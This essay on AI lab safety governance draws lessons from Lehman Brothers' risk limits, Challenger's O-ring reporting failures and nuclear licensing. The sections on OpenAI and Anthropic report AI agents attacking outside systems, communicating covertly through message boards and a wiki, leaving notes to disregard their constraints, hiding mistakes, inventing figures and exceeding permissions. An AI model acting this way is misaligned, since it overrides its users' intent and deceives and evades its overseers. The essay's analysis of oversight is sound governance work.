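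Lehman raised the limit again to make room for Archstone, and still exceeded it. In October 2007 usage was more than 20 percent above the new limit, and the SEC's staff knew this. The excess ended only when management raised the limit a third time, to $4.0 billion, 74 percent higher than a year earlier.

Valukas told Congress that Lehman's models calculated its risk accurately and that its procedures included reporting breaches of its risk limits to the board. His account is broadly right but too generous to Lehman about the summer of 2007. Lehman's management adjusted both the risk usage figure and the limit, and a daily comparison of the two works only if nobody can adjust either to suit the business.

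The executives had expanded successfully during the downturn of 2001–02 while competitors retreated, and they expected to do so again. Valukas concluded that their decisions were poor in hindsight but gave no grounds for a lawsuit, because the limits were internal guides that management was legally free to exceed. He also said that Lehman's collapse had many causes. But Archstone was one of the investments that put the bank "on or over the brink", and Lehman would not have made that investment if it had kept to its limits. In the summer of 2007, when some executives feared that the bank couldn't fund everything it had promised, one of them, Ian Lowitt, wrote that "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits".

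### Stress tests without the property

Lehman also ran monthly stress tests, which estimated its losses in 13 or 14 imagined crises, such as a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash. The tests covered stocks, bonds and other freely traded assets, but not commercial property or stakes in private companies. This omission did little harm when Lehman introduced the tests in about 2005, because the bank owned few such assets. Lehman then made these assets the centre of its growth without adding them to the tests. Until late 2007 the tests also omitted, apparently by mistake, takeover loans that Lehman had promised but not yet paid out.

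The test results that Lehman shared with the SEC showed losses of less than $4 billion in every scenario, but the tests left out its property and private stakes. In 2008 its staff tried including them. One experimental run showed a loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from the added assets, and another showed a loss of $13.4 billion, of which $10.9 billion came from them. The assets missing from the regular tests therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the loss in each run. By then Lehman had owned these assets for some time, and senior management never saw the results of the experimental runs.

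The board's risk committee did receive a document in January 2008 that mentioned the exclusions. None of the directors Valukas asked could remember noticing it, and some thought the exclusions were reasonable anyway.

An AI lab could make the same mistake without anyone meaning to mislead. Suppose it designs its tests for a chatbot and then moves its business to agents that work unsupervised for days. The test scores may stay below the threshold because the tests don't cover the new activity. Whenever the company's strategy changes, whoever sets the limits should review what the tests leave out.

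### Antoncic and her successor

Valukas found that in 2006 and 2007 Lehman's risk function reported to the head of a business line, which broke an SEC rule. Antoncic belonged to the committee that was supposed to respond when Lehman exceeded its firm-wide limit, but the other members were the finance chief and the executive committee, which had chosen the growth strategy.

Michael Gelband, the head of the bond and loan division, had also opposed some of the takeover loans. He lost his post in May 2007, partly because Fuld wanted faster growth. His successor, Roger Nagioff, soon shared his worries but thought he would get only one chance to persuade Fuld. Nagioff showed Fuld that the bank could lose $3.2 billion on these loans, and in June he won permission to reduce its outstanding promises to lend from $36 billion to $20 billion. Between their first conversation about the loans and the slowdown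 in August, Lehman promised to lend another $25.4 billion.

In September 2007 Lehman replaced Antoncic with O'Meara. Press reports later said the bank had removed her for her opposition. Valukas confirms that she opposed many of the loans and that the executives overruled her.

O'Meara's record is mixed. In May, according to a risk manager's email, he had "significant concerns" about the size of the property business and the capital tied up in deals like Archstone. But he gave the board the reassuring average in June, and as finance chief he had sat on the committee responsible for breaches of the limit. Valukas also found enough evidence to support a legal claim that O'Meara, as finance chief, failed to disclose an accounting device that made the bank's debts look smaller at the end of each quarter. Valukas did not decide whether the claim would succeed.

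Replacing Antoncic with a more forceful officer might not have helped much. The chief risk officer could measure the excess and object to it, but the people who wanted to exceed the limit also controlled it. Two weeks before the bankruptcy, a colleague wrote to O'Meara that the risk function "lacked sufficient authority within the Firm".

### How nuclear operators hold a limit

A nuclear operator faces the same temptation when a repair is slow or a part arrives with a defect. An item that does not meet its requirements is called a nonconformance. Under Appendix B, the operator must keep the item from being installed by mistake, then follow a written procedure to accept, reject, repair or rework it. Operators can also write hold points, like those in British plants, into their work documents.

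The work is on hold until somebody resolves the problem, so the people who want to proceed bear the delay. At Lehman, by contrast, the business kept growing while the executives considered what to do about the excess over the limit.

The most important operating limits are part of a reactor's licence, in a document called the technical specifications. A typical limit requires two separate emergency cooling systems to be ready for use. If one fails, the operator must restore it within 72 hours or shut the reactor down. If the repair is taking too long, the plant manager can't simply extend the deadline to 96 hours. An extension requires a licence amendment, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to approve, ordinarily after public notice.

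The commission can relax these limits by approving an urgent amendment or by deciding not to enforce a requirement for a short time, and operators may depart from the licence in an emergency to protect the public. Outside an emergency, anyone who wants a limit relaxed has to convince someone who has no deadline to meet, as with NASA's technical authority.

A lab could copy much of this without a regulator. It would attach a response and a deadline to its threshold, such as "if a model passes this test, stop training within 24 hours unless these safeguards are working". A board committee could hold the power to change the wording. The engineering behind the threshold would be harder to copy, since labs still have no agreed unit for measuring danger.

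### Who can change an AI lab's thresholds

Anthropic has published the clearest amendment procedure. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lehman's risk officer had no role comparable to the Responsible Scaling Officer's. Anthropic's trustees cannot veto a change, however, and the company may wait until the day it takes effect to publish it.

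At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides, as it does on releases. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 allowed for substantial revision without naming anyone who had to approve a new threshold. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of making a material change to its framework. The public may therefore not learn of a looser threshold until after the lab has relied on it.

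The three labs made changes in both directions in 2025 and 2026. These are the main ones.

| Date and framework | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| April 2025, OpenAI 2 | New research into models that deliberately do badly on tests | Persuasion no longer covered; "High" models releasable with safeguards |
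| May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| September 2025, Google DeepMind 3 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | |
| February 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | Regular public reports on overall risk | No general promise to hold models back until safeguards are adequate |
| July 2026, Anthropic 3.4 | Disclosure of every redaction in public risk reports | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; complete reports guaranteed to only 200 employees |

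OpenAI's change was smaller than it looks. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. That ceiling applied to the risk left after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could have passed under the old rule too. Dropping persuasion was a clearer loosening. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning, but those don't require a decision about safeguards before release. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for a very similar danger, so the evidence didn't obviously favor dropping it.

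Readers also had trouble finding out what OpenAI had changed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned them not to rely on the company's list of changes because it was incomplete. Anthropic makes its changes easier to find. It publishes marked-up comparisons of recent versions, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the thresholds that had changed since the previous report.

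Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The biggest change in the February 2026 version was to turn many of these requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone.

### Clauses about competitors

All three labs have tied some of their limits to what other companies do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported that this could apply even to a model OpenAI rated a "critical risk". Under its own conditions, OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework contained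 a looser clause, under which the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a convincing case for its safety. The promise does not cover the situation in which competitors are close behind and careless, which may be the most likely one. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in that situation but does not commit to one.

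A serious argument for these clauses is that if only the careful companies stop, the careless ones will set the pace of development, and the careful ones may lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Lehman's reason for dropping its cap on single loans was similar but more self-interested: competitors could do deals that it couldn't. Their larger loans did not make Lehman's any safer. Similarly, a competitor's reckless release may reduce the benefit of holding a model back, but it doesn't reduce the harm that model could do.

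### When a threshold was a guess

The labs reply that their early thresholds were guesses, and that it would be foolish to keep a bad guess. Anthropic's first policy required stronger protections for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In 2024 the company downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint that called for further study. Anthropic explains in its change log that it had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and later concluded that the abilities it had described did not justify the stronger protections.

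This reply is sound but incomplete. A ferry company that sets its limit at 2.5-metre waves before anyone has tested the hulls may later find that three metres is safe, or that two metres is dangerous. A limit that is much too strict also does harm, because staff get used to asking for exemptions.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that a company can revise a limit without evading it. The threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress, which the company found so hard to define that it revised the wording in both April and July 2026. The July version clarified that the threshold isn't met if progress is steady or slowing, even when AI is doing much of the work. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, even though the July revision had looked like a convenient narrowing. Anthropic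 based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, although it did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. Lehman, by contrast, left the Archstone deal out of its figures until after it had committed to it.

Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. Later that month, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The pause shows that Anthropic was willing, but because it was voluntary, the company can also decide to end it.

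### A rule for revisions

Lehman's record suggests that loosening a limit is justified if new evidence shows the danger is smaller than people thought and someone who gains nothing from the looser limit accepts that evidence before the company acts on it. A tighter limit can take effect at once, since tightening a limit by mistake usually causes only delay.

All three of Lehman's limit increases fail the test. Management offered no evidence that the loans and buildings had become safer, and the second and third increases came after the bank was over the limit. The first increase fails even though the board agreed to it, because the directors accepted an argument about growth. The ferry company would pass if an independent shipyard tested the hulls in three-metre waves and the safety officer accepted the results before the next storm.

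Two practices would make the rule easier to apply. A company that changes its method of calculation should report results under both the old and new methods for a year, so that directors can see how much of the extra room comes from the new method. It should also ask whether it would have made the change if no current product were near the limit. Anthropic has already made a similar promise about the goals in its safety roadmap, saying it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't achieve it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each completed or changed goal, so outsiders can check. The same promise would be more valuable for thresholds than for goals.

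Anthropic's change of May 2025 is a difficult case. The company decided that its security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Its reason was that an employee who might steal a model added little to the weapons risk the standard was meant to address. This may well be correct, but Anthropic made the judgment itself, just before it had to meet the standard. A published opinion from an outside reviewer would have made the judgment much easier to believe.

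Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy does not count as a correction under the rule, because the company's main reason was the behaviour of other companies. If a lab still decides that going ahead is the lesser evil, it should leave the threshold unchanged, state that the model exceeds it, and record who accepted the extra danger. Anthropic's policy partly does this by requiring the company to acknowledge significant risks even when it argues that its own models add little to them.

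OpenAI's next revision of its framework will be a harder test. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) records that in August the company made its warning about Astra public within a day of reaching that conclusion. Lehman took far longer to disclose its problems to its own board. But OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the time, so the people drafting the new thresholds knew which model would have to meet them. Under the rule, OpenAI would judge Astra by the 2025 text until the Safety and Security Committee approved a new one, and would publish the result under both texts.

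## Getting warnings to the people who decide

A board committee can enforce a threshold only if someone tells it about results that approach it. Lehman's senior managers never saw the stress tests that included the bank's property. Most of the people who approved shuttle launches knew little about the booster joint that destroyed Challenger, even though engineers had found damage in the joint, measured it and given it a tracking number. The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA's reporting had misled Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, without anyone intending to deceive him.

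### The booster joint

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel cases full of solid fuel. Workers at the Kennedy Space Center assembled the stack at what NASA called field joints, and another joint attached the nozzle. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter inch thick, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. A layer of putty was meant to keep the gas off the rings, and the second ring was a backup in case the first leaked.

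In a 1977 test, pressure bent the joint's metal parts apart, although the designers had expected it to push them together. This meant the second ring could lose contact with the metal a fraction of a second after ignition and might fail along with the first. Engineers at Marshall objected to the design almost at once. Morton Thiokol, the manufacturer, thought the movement was too small to matter, and the two sides were still waiting for a test to settle the argument when Challenger flew.

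NASA graded every component by what its failure could cause. Criticality 1 meant loss of the crew or vehicle, Criticality 2 meant loss of the mission, and everything else was Criticality 3. An added R, for "redundant", meant that the part had a backup, so both would have to fail. The field joint was rated 1R in 1980. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall removed the R. NASA's rules required a backup for a Criticality 1 part, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

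### What the programme office stopped hearing

NASA managed the shuttle in three tiers. Project offices, such as the one for the boosters at Marshall, answered to a programme office at the Johnson Space Center, which answered to headquarters. Until March 1983, the projects had to tell the programme office about every problem with flight-critical hardware, any trends, and how they had resolved each case. After that, they had to report only problems with hardware that several projects shared or that connected one project's equipment to another's. Marshall apparently no longer had to report a burnt seal inside a booster. An older rule about in-flight anomalies may still have required it to, but that rule dated from the test flights, and staff could easily have thought the new one replaced it.

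The change came from Martin Raines, Johnson's own director of safety, reliability and quality assurance. He later explained that the old requirements were not productive once the shuttle was operational, and they may well have produced a lot of useless paper. But he filtered the reports by where a part was instead of by what its failure could do. In 1984 and 1985 Marshall sent its monthly list of open problems to many people, none of them in the programme's management. One copy went to a flight control engineer at Johnson, where a safety contractor received statistics about the problems but no descriptions of them.

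A better rule would base the duty to report on the worst that could happen. The commission argued that anomalies in Criticality 1 equipment must reach every level of management, and a named person at each level could confirm receiving them. The rule should also be hard to narrow. The programme office approved the 1983 change, which reduced what the office itself was told. The level above the recipients should make that decision. At an AI lab, the board would therefore have to approve any cut in what the chief executive and the safety group receive.

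Even the reports that did go up lost important details on the way. In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its booster joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, and hot gas got past the first O-ring in two field joints. Thiokol's analysis filled 18 pages and warned that cold made such leaks more likely. Nine days later, headquarters saw one chart, which left out temperature and described the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy". NASA had officially stopped relying on the second O-ring as a backup two years earlier. One remedy is to have the author of the original analysis check the summary, then send both.

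### Damage that nobody plotted

Only one of the first nine shuttle flights came back with a damaged field joint. The commission reported that more than half did from the tenth flight on. Its own flight-by-flight table shows field joint damage on only six of the fifteen flights before Challenger, but damage to a field or nozzle joint on twelve of them. The increase was abrupt by either count. Marshall's reliability and quality assurance staff never assembled the figures properly. Their director, Wiley Bunn, said that if they had, "the data just jumps off the page at you".

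A chart would also have suggested a cause. Before each launch, workers blew air between the two rings to check the seal. NASA raised the pressure of this test because putty could hide a leak at low pressure, but the stronger blast left holes in the putty that could let hot gas reach the rings. The Presidential Commission found that the share of flights with damage to nozzle joints rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after the first increase in pressure, and to 88 percent after the second. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall suspected the connection in 1984, but both organisations kept the higher pressure because they wanted proof that the seals worked.

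The effect of temperature was easier to miss. On the eve of the Challenger launch, managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, since damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. When the undamaged flights are included, field joints suffered damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If cold made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data. But Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, far colder than on any earlier flight.

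Someone has to be responsible for the chart, and that person should work outside the project. They should record uneventful flights as well as those with damage, and bring the chart to every launch review even if no one asks for it.

### A backup that existed on paper

After Marshall removed the R, staff there and at Thiokol kept writing 1R on most of their problem reports. The tracking system still had the wrong label on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident. John Young, the chief astronaut, referred to "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

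Correcting the forms would not have been enough, because several managers who knew about the change still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying with one dependable ring, told investigators, "I was hoping for 1R". People who regard a label as a formality won't become more careful when it changes. Whoever changes a label should therefore list the decisions that relied on the old one and have someone make those decisions again. For the booster, that would have meant justifying the next launch without counting on the second ring.

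### More than twice the predicted damage

The damage on flight 51-B, which flew at the end of April 1985, should have ended the argument. Engineers had predicted in February that a nozzle joint would lose at most 0.070 inches of its first ring and 0.004 inches of its second. On 25 June, after another shuttle had already flown, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from 51-B and found that the first ring had never sealed. That ring had lost 0.171 inches and the second had lost 0.032 inches, which were 2.4 and eight times the predicted maximums.

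The commission calculated that the same overshoot in a field joint would erode a ring by 0.225 inches. In tests, the rings had sealed with 0.125 inches cut away. The second ring in a field joint might not have helped.

Marshall decided that the leak check on that nozzle had missed a faulty ring, and raised the test pressure. This was a plausible explanation for one joint, but Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joint was suspect too. When headquarters reviewed the next launch on 2 July, the briefing covered the failed ring but left out that the erosion had far exceeded the prediction.

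A result like this means that the part is damaged and that the engineers have misunderstood it, so repairing the part solves only half the problem. The result should automatically suspend every approval that relies on the same prediction and go to the level of management above the project. The issue should stay open until somebody who did not make the original prediction has explained why it was wrong and tested a new one. NASA and Thiokol instead tended to raise the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Feynman, who also sat on the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette".

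### Six waivers and a mistaken closure

In July 1985 Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, NASA's term for a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for each of the next six flights. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the programme office about the constraint, but it did not. The commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any launch review briefing. Mulloy understood a constraint to mean that the problem had to be reviewed before each flight, so by that definition he was respecting it.

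In December 1985, Marshall's director of engineering wanted long-open problems closed. Brian Russell of Thiokol listed 17 reasons to close the O-ring erosion problem, although a Thiokol team was still looking for a fix. When the commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the request to close the problem, but the staff who ran the tracking system marked it closed on 23 January 1986. Challenger launched five days later with no launch constraint on record and no waiver.

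A manager who needs the launch to go ahead should not be able to waive a constraint alone, and a second waiver for the same problem should go to the next level up. Somebody outside the project should have to confirm that a fix is in place and works before an item is closed. The item should stay open if the project only has a plan to find a fix.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the Challenger launch decision to what she called the normalisation of deviance: each flight that survived some damage made that damage look normal, and it became the baseline for the next decision. She had set out to test whether rule-breaking was to blame. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that years in the archives led her to this subtler explanation and challenged some of her starting assumptions.

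Better reporting might not have saved Challenger either. On 19 August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed briefing that covered the field joint's lack of a good second seal but ended with the advice that it was safe to keep flying. The managers followed that advice, though the commission thought the damage history alone should have made headquarters demand a fix before the next launch.

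### Early signs at OpenAI

OpenAI also had several weeks' notice before its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a team inside the company had already seen an AI agent using an internal system as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. The team saw this in late May, and The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* notes that OpenAI's teams did not raise the alarm. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted on-call staff, who traced the activity to agents using a message board and decided that the test could continue.

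This may have been a reasonable decision about a single alert, since staff who stopped a test at every odd event would stop many tests. But with a shared log, the staff would have seen that agents had done the same thing a month earlier. OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly learned to get around obstacles in unintended ways during one training run, and that its training had sometimes rewarded them for it. As with NASA's leak check, a routine procedure may have been making the problem worse, and someone tracking how often it happened could have noticed sooner.

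OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule improves how the company handles each alarm, but counting alarms over months is a separate job. The company divides its risks among several leaders, so one person would have to collect the cases from all of them to count them.

An incident should also prompt a review of the model's risk rating. Four days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that safety experts thought the company might already have crossed its own red lines. Staff who keep using the old rating until the next scheduled review would be relying on an outdated rating, as the engineers did when they kept writing 1R.

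### Access before wide internal use

Safety staff can report only on models they have seen. Under its governance framework of May 2026, OpenAI draws on investigations of serious incidents "if applicable". It "may" also assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but this wording does not guarantee an early look.

In 2026 OpenAI gave some staff access to an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reported that this limited, monitored use revealed unwanted behaviour that its existing deployment tests had not captured. If the company had opened the model to everyone at once, the same behaviour could have appeared in hundreds of projects before anyone understood it. A lab could make this stage a hold point, where a small group uses the model under monitoring,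 safety staff read the records themselves, and the lab widens access only after they agree.

Safety staff also need enough time. In 2024, OpenAI squeezed the safety review of its GPT-4o model into a single week. techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi* reproduces an account in which a spokesperson said the launch "didn't cut corners", while an unnamed company representative conceded that it was not the best way to do it. A week is even less adequate for newer agents. If a realistic test takes two days, a week allows about three rounds of testing and fixing. A lab could publish the number of days between finishing a model and deciding to release it, so that outsiders could see whether that time is shrinking.

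### What the public learned, and when

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July (Fortune, 2026). The company did not mention then that its agents had also taken over a German-language coding wiki and used it as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. Outside researchers published that case in early September. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents went rogue*.

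NASA's staff used nearly the same reasoning when they passed over joint damage that was "within the data base" of earlier flights. A repeated problem may teach an engineer little about the mechanism, but someone tracking a trend needs to know about it. OpenAI did not say when it had learned about the wiki, according to Fortune, so outsiders could not tell how long the report had taken to reach the company's leaders.

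On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of AI agents misbehaving and a procedure for reporting future ones. In one case, a model left itself notes to disregard its normal constraints, and OpenAI found 27 instances of this. Other models hid mistakes, invented figures or put files on public websites without permission. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

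| OpenAI case | Earliest known sign | First public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Late May 2026 | 21 July 2026 | About 8 weeks |
| German wiki | Mid-May 2026 | Early September 2026, by outsiders | About 16 weeks |
| Files on public websites | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |

Reluctance to publish may not explain all of the last delay. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six reports as covering behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, so the company may not have noticed what happened in October until spring.

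Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a case to the safety and alignment teams. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. The company favours disclosure even when nobody is sure that a case matters, which is a clear improvement on waiting for something new. By mid-October, Fortune had counted 19 published cases, most of them from May or June.

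The procedure is weakest for the cases that could embarrass the company most. Complicated incidents involving other organisations go on a slower track with no fixed deadline, and employees whom the reviewers overrule can appeal to senior leadership, who have the most to lose from publication. The procedure is also voluntary. OpenAI says the industry has no standard for such reports, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice. Under the code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm within fifteen. OpenAI's complaint is still partly fair, because misbehaviour that harms nobody can fall outside those categories.

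Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. The first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which may have prompted Anthropic to look for incidents or to disclose them. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that their instructions described as simulations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both companies later admitted that their incidents had gone further than they first reported, and put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

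That judgment affects when the lab can close the case. An engineer can close such an incident by correcting the setting if the lab files it as a configuration mistake, but an incident filed as misaligned behaviour stays open until somebody shows that the models act differently. Investigators also need the original records, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep specific information and hand it over on request.

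Outsiders have begun to count the published cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. The count depends on what companies choose to disclose, so it could rise because models behave worse or because labs disclose more. Only the labs know how many cases they have not published and how many runs went normally.

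A lab's board can ask for a one-page monthly report on safety problems. It would list every open problem, its age and how often somebody has gone ahead despite it, along with every problem closed since the last meeting and who closed it. In January 1986, such a report would have listed six waivers of the booster constraint.

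## Running the decision to go ahead or stop

One more warning about the booster joints was in fact discussed at a meeting. On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol saw the weather forecast and objected. Thirty-four people then spent about two and a half hours on a conference call discussing whether the joints would seal. They had most of the facts they needed but reached the wrong conclusion.

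### The night before the launch

NASA called off the launch of Challenger at 12:36 p.m. on 27 January 1986 because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. At 2 p.m. the managers in charge of the countdown learned that temperatures would stay in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5°C) for some eleven hours. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, they discussed water drains and emergency showers but not the O-rings.

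In Utah, Robert Ebeling of Thiokol heard the forecast and gathered his engineers. He then phoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, who told him to involve the head of engineering. McDonald wanted the launch temperature to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

On a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon to launch. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood this as advice to delay and wanted to warn Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center. But Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised some questions that needed study, and he decided not to tell Aldrich.

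The main call began at 8:45 p.m., with sixteen people from Marshall and eighteen from Thiokol. No one had thought to invite safety, reliability or quality assurance staff. Nobody from Aldrich's office or headquarters took part either, which was usual for a review at this level, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of Marshall.

Thiokol's engineers explained that cold would stiffen the rings and thicken the grease around them, so the first ring would move into place more slowly. By then the joint might have opened too far for the second ring to help. Roger Boisjoly, one of the company's seal specialists, said that using a cold ring was like trying to push a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The coldest flight so far, at 53°F, had left black grease between the rings. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, presented the conclusion that the shuttle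 should not launch if the rings were colder than 53°F.

The managers at Marshall disliked this. Somebody pointed out that soot had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly could not put a number on his worry and said only that the launch was "away from goodness" in the data they had. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy head of engineering, said he was "appalled" by the reasoning, but he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and asked whether it wanted him to wait until April.

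Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch over his engineers' objections. He then asked for five minutes off the call.

The private discussion lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, opened by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint for them again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both men gave up when they saw nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision without polling the engineers.

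At about eleven Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. He said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not. NASA had officially stopped relying on the second ring three years earlier. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol had muted its line during the discussion, so the people at Marshall had not heard the engineers repeat their objections.

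### A refusal that stopped nothing

McDonald was in Florida and took no part in the discussion in Utah. In an account broadcast by Michigan Public (2021), he said that his job was to sign and submit the official launch form and that he refused. Chapman University's *Engineer who tried to stop Challenger launch donates papers to Chapman* (2016) reports that he called the refusal one of the smartest things he ever did. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster normally signed such documents.

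Both accounts may be honest. A required signature gives someone a veto only if nobody else can sign instead. McDonald's refusal had no effect because Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it to Florida at about 11:45 p.m.

McDonald also argued with the NASA managers in person. He asked how they could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for, and said he would not want to explain that to a board of inquiry. He gave them three reasons to cancel: the O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and rough seas that were driving back the booster recovery ships. They told him these were not his concern, but said they would pass them on as advice.

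At about 11:30 Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich and discussed the ice and the ships, including the likely loss of the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the argument about the seals. Mulloy told the commission that the argument was an issue for his own level of management, which had resolved it. At five in the morning he and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it. Lucas was not in the chain that approved launches, and he told nobody above him.

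After the accident, the commission's chairman asked Aldrich, Jesse Moore at headquarters, the director of the Kennedy Space Center and the launch director, Gene Thomas, whether they had known before the launch that Thiokol had objected. All four said no, and Thomas added that they would not have launched if they had known. That claim is easy to make in hindsight and can't be tested, because none of them had to decide knowing about the objection.

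### Who had to prove what

Lund later explained why he reversed his recommendation. Thiokol usually had to convince a sceptical Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He and his colleagues looked for proof that the motor would fail, couldn't find any, and recommended launching. He realised only days later that the roles had switched.

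The burden of proof settles the decision when the evidence is inconclusive. By the end of the call, everybody agreed that it was. NASA's normal rule would have kept the shuttle on the ground, but the rule had been reversed, so the shuttle launched. The engineers could never have met the reversed burden. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that any proof that the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them didn't.

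The same thing happened the next morning with Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Ice had formed on the launch tower overnight, and Rockwell worried that pieces would hit the heat-protection tiles. Its president for shuttle work told his staff in Florida to make sure NASA knew that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. At the nine o'clock meeting, they said instead that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as a small extra risk that nobody could measure, and went ahead. Another NASA engineer said that the statement "just didn't come across" as one of Rockwell's usual refusals.

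The commission blamed Rockwell for giving ambiguous advice and NASA for appearing to ask a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident, but the incident makes it harder to attribute the reversal to Mulloy's temper, since Aldrich ran that meeting and knew nothing about the previous night's argument.

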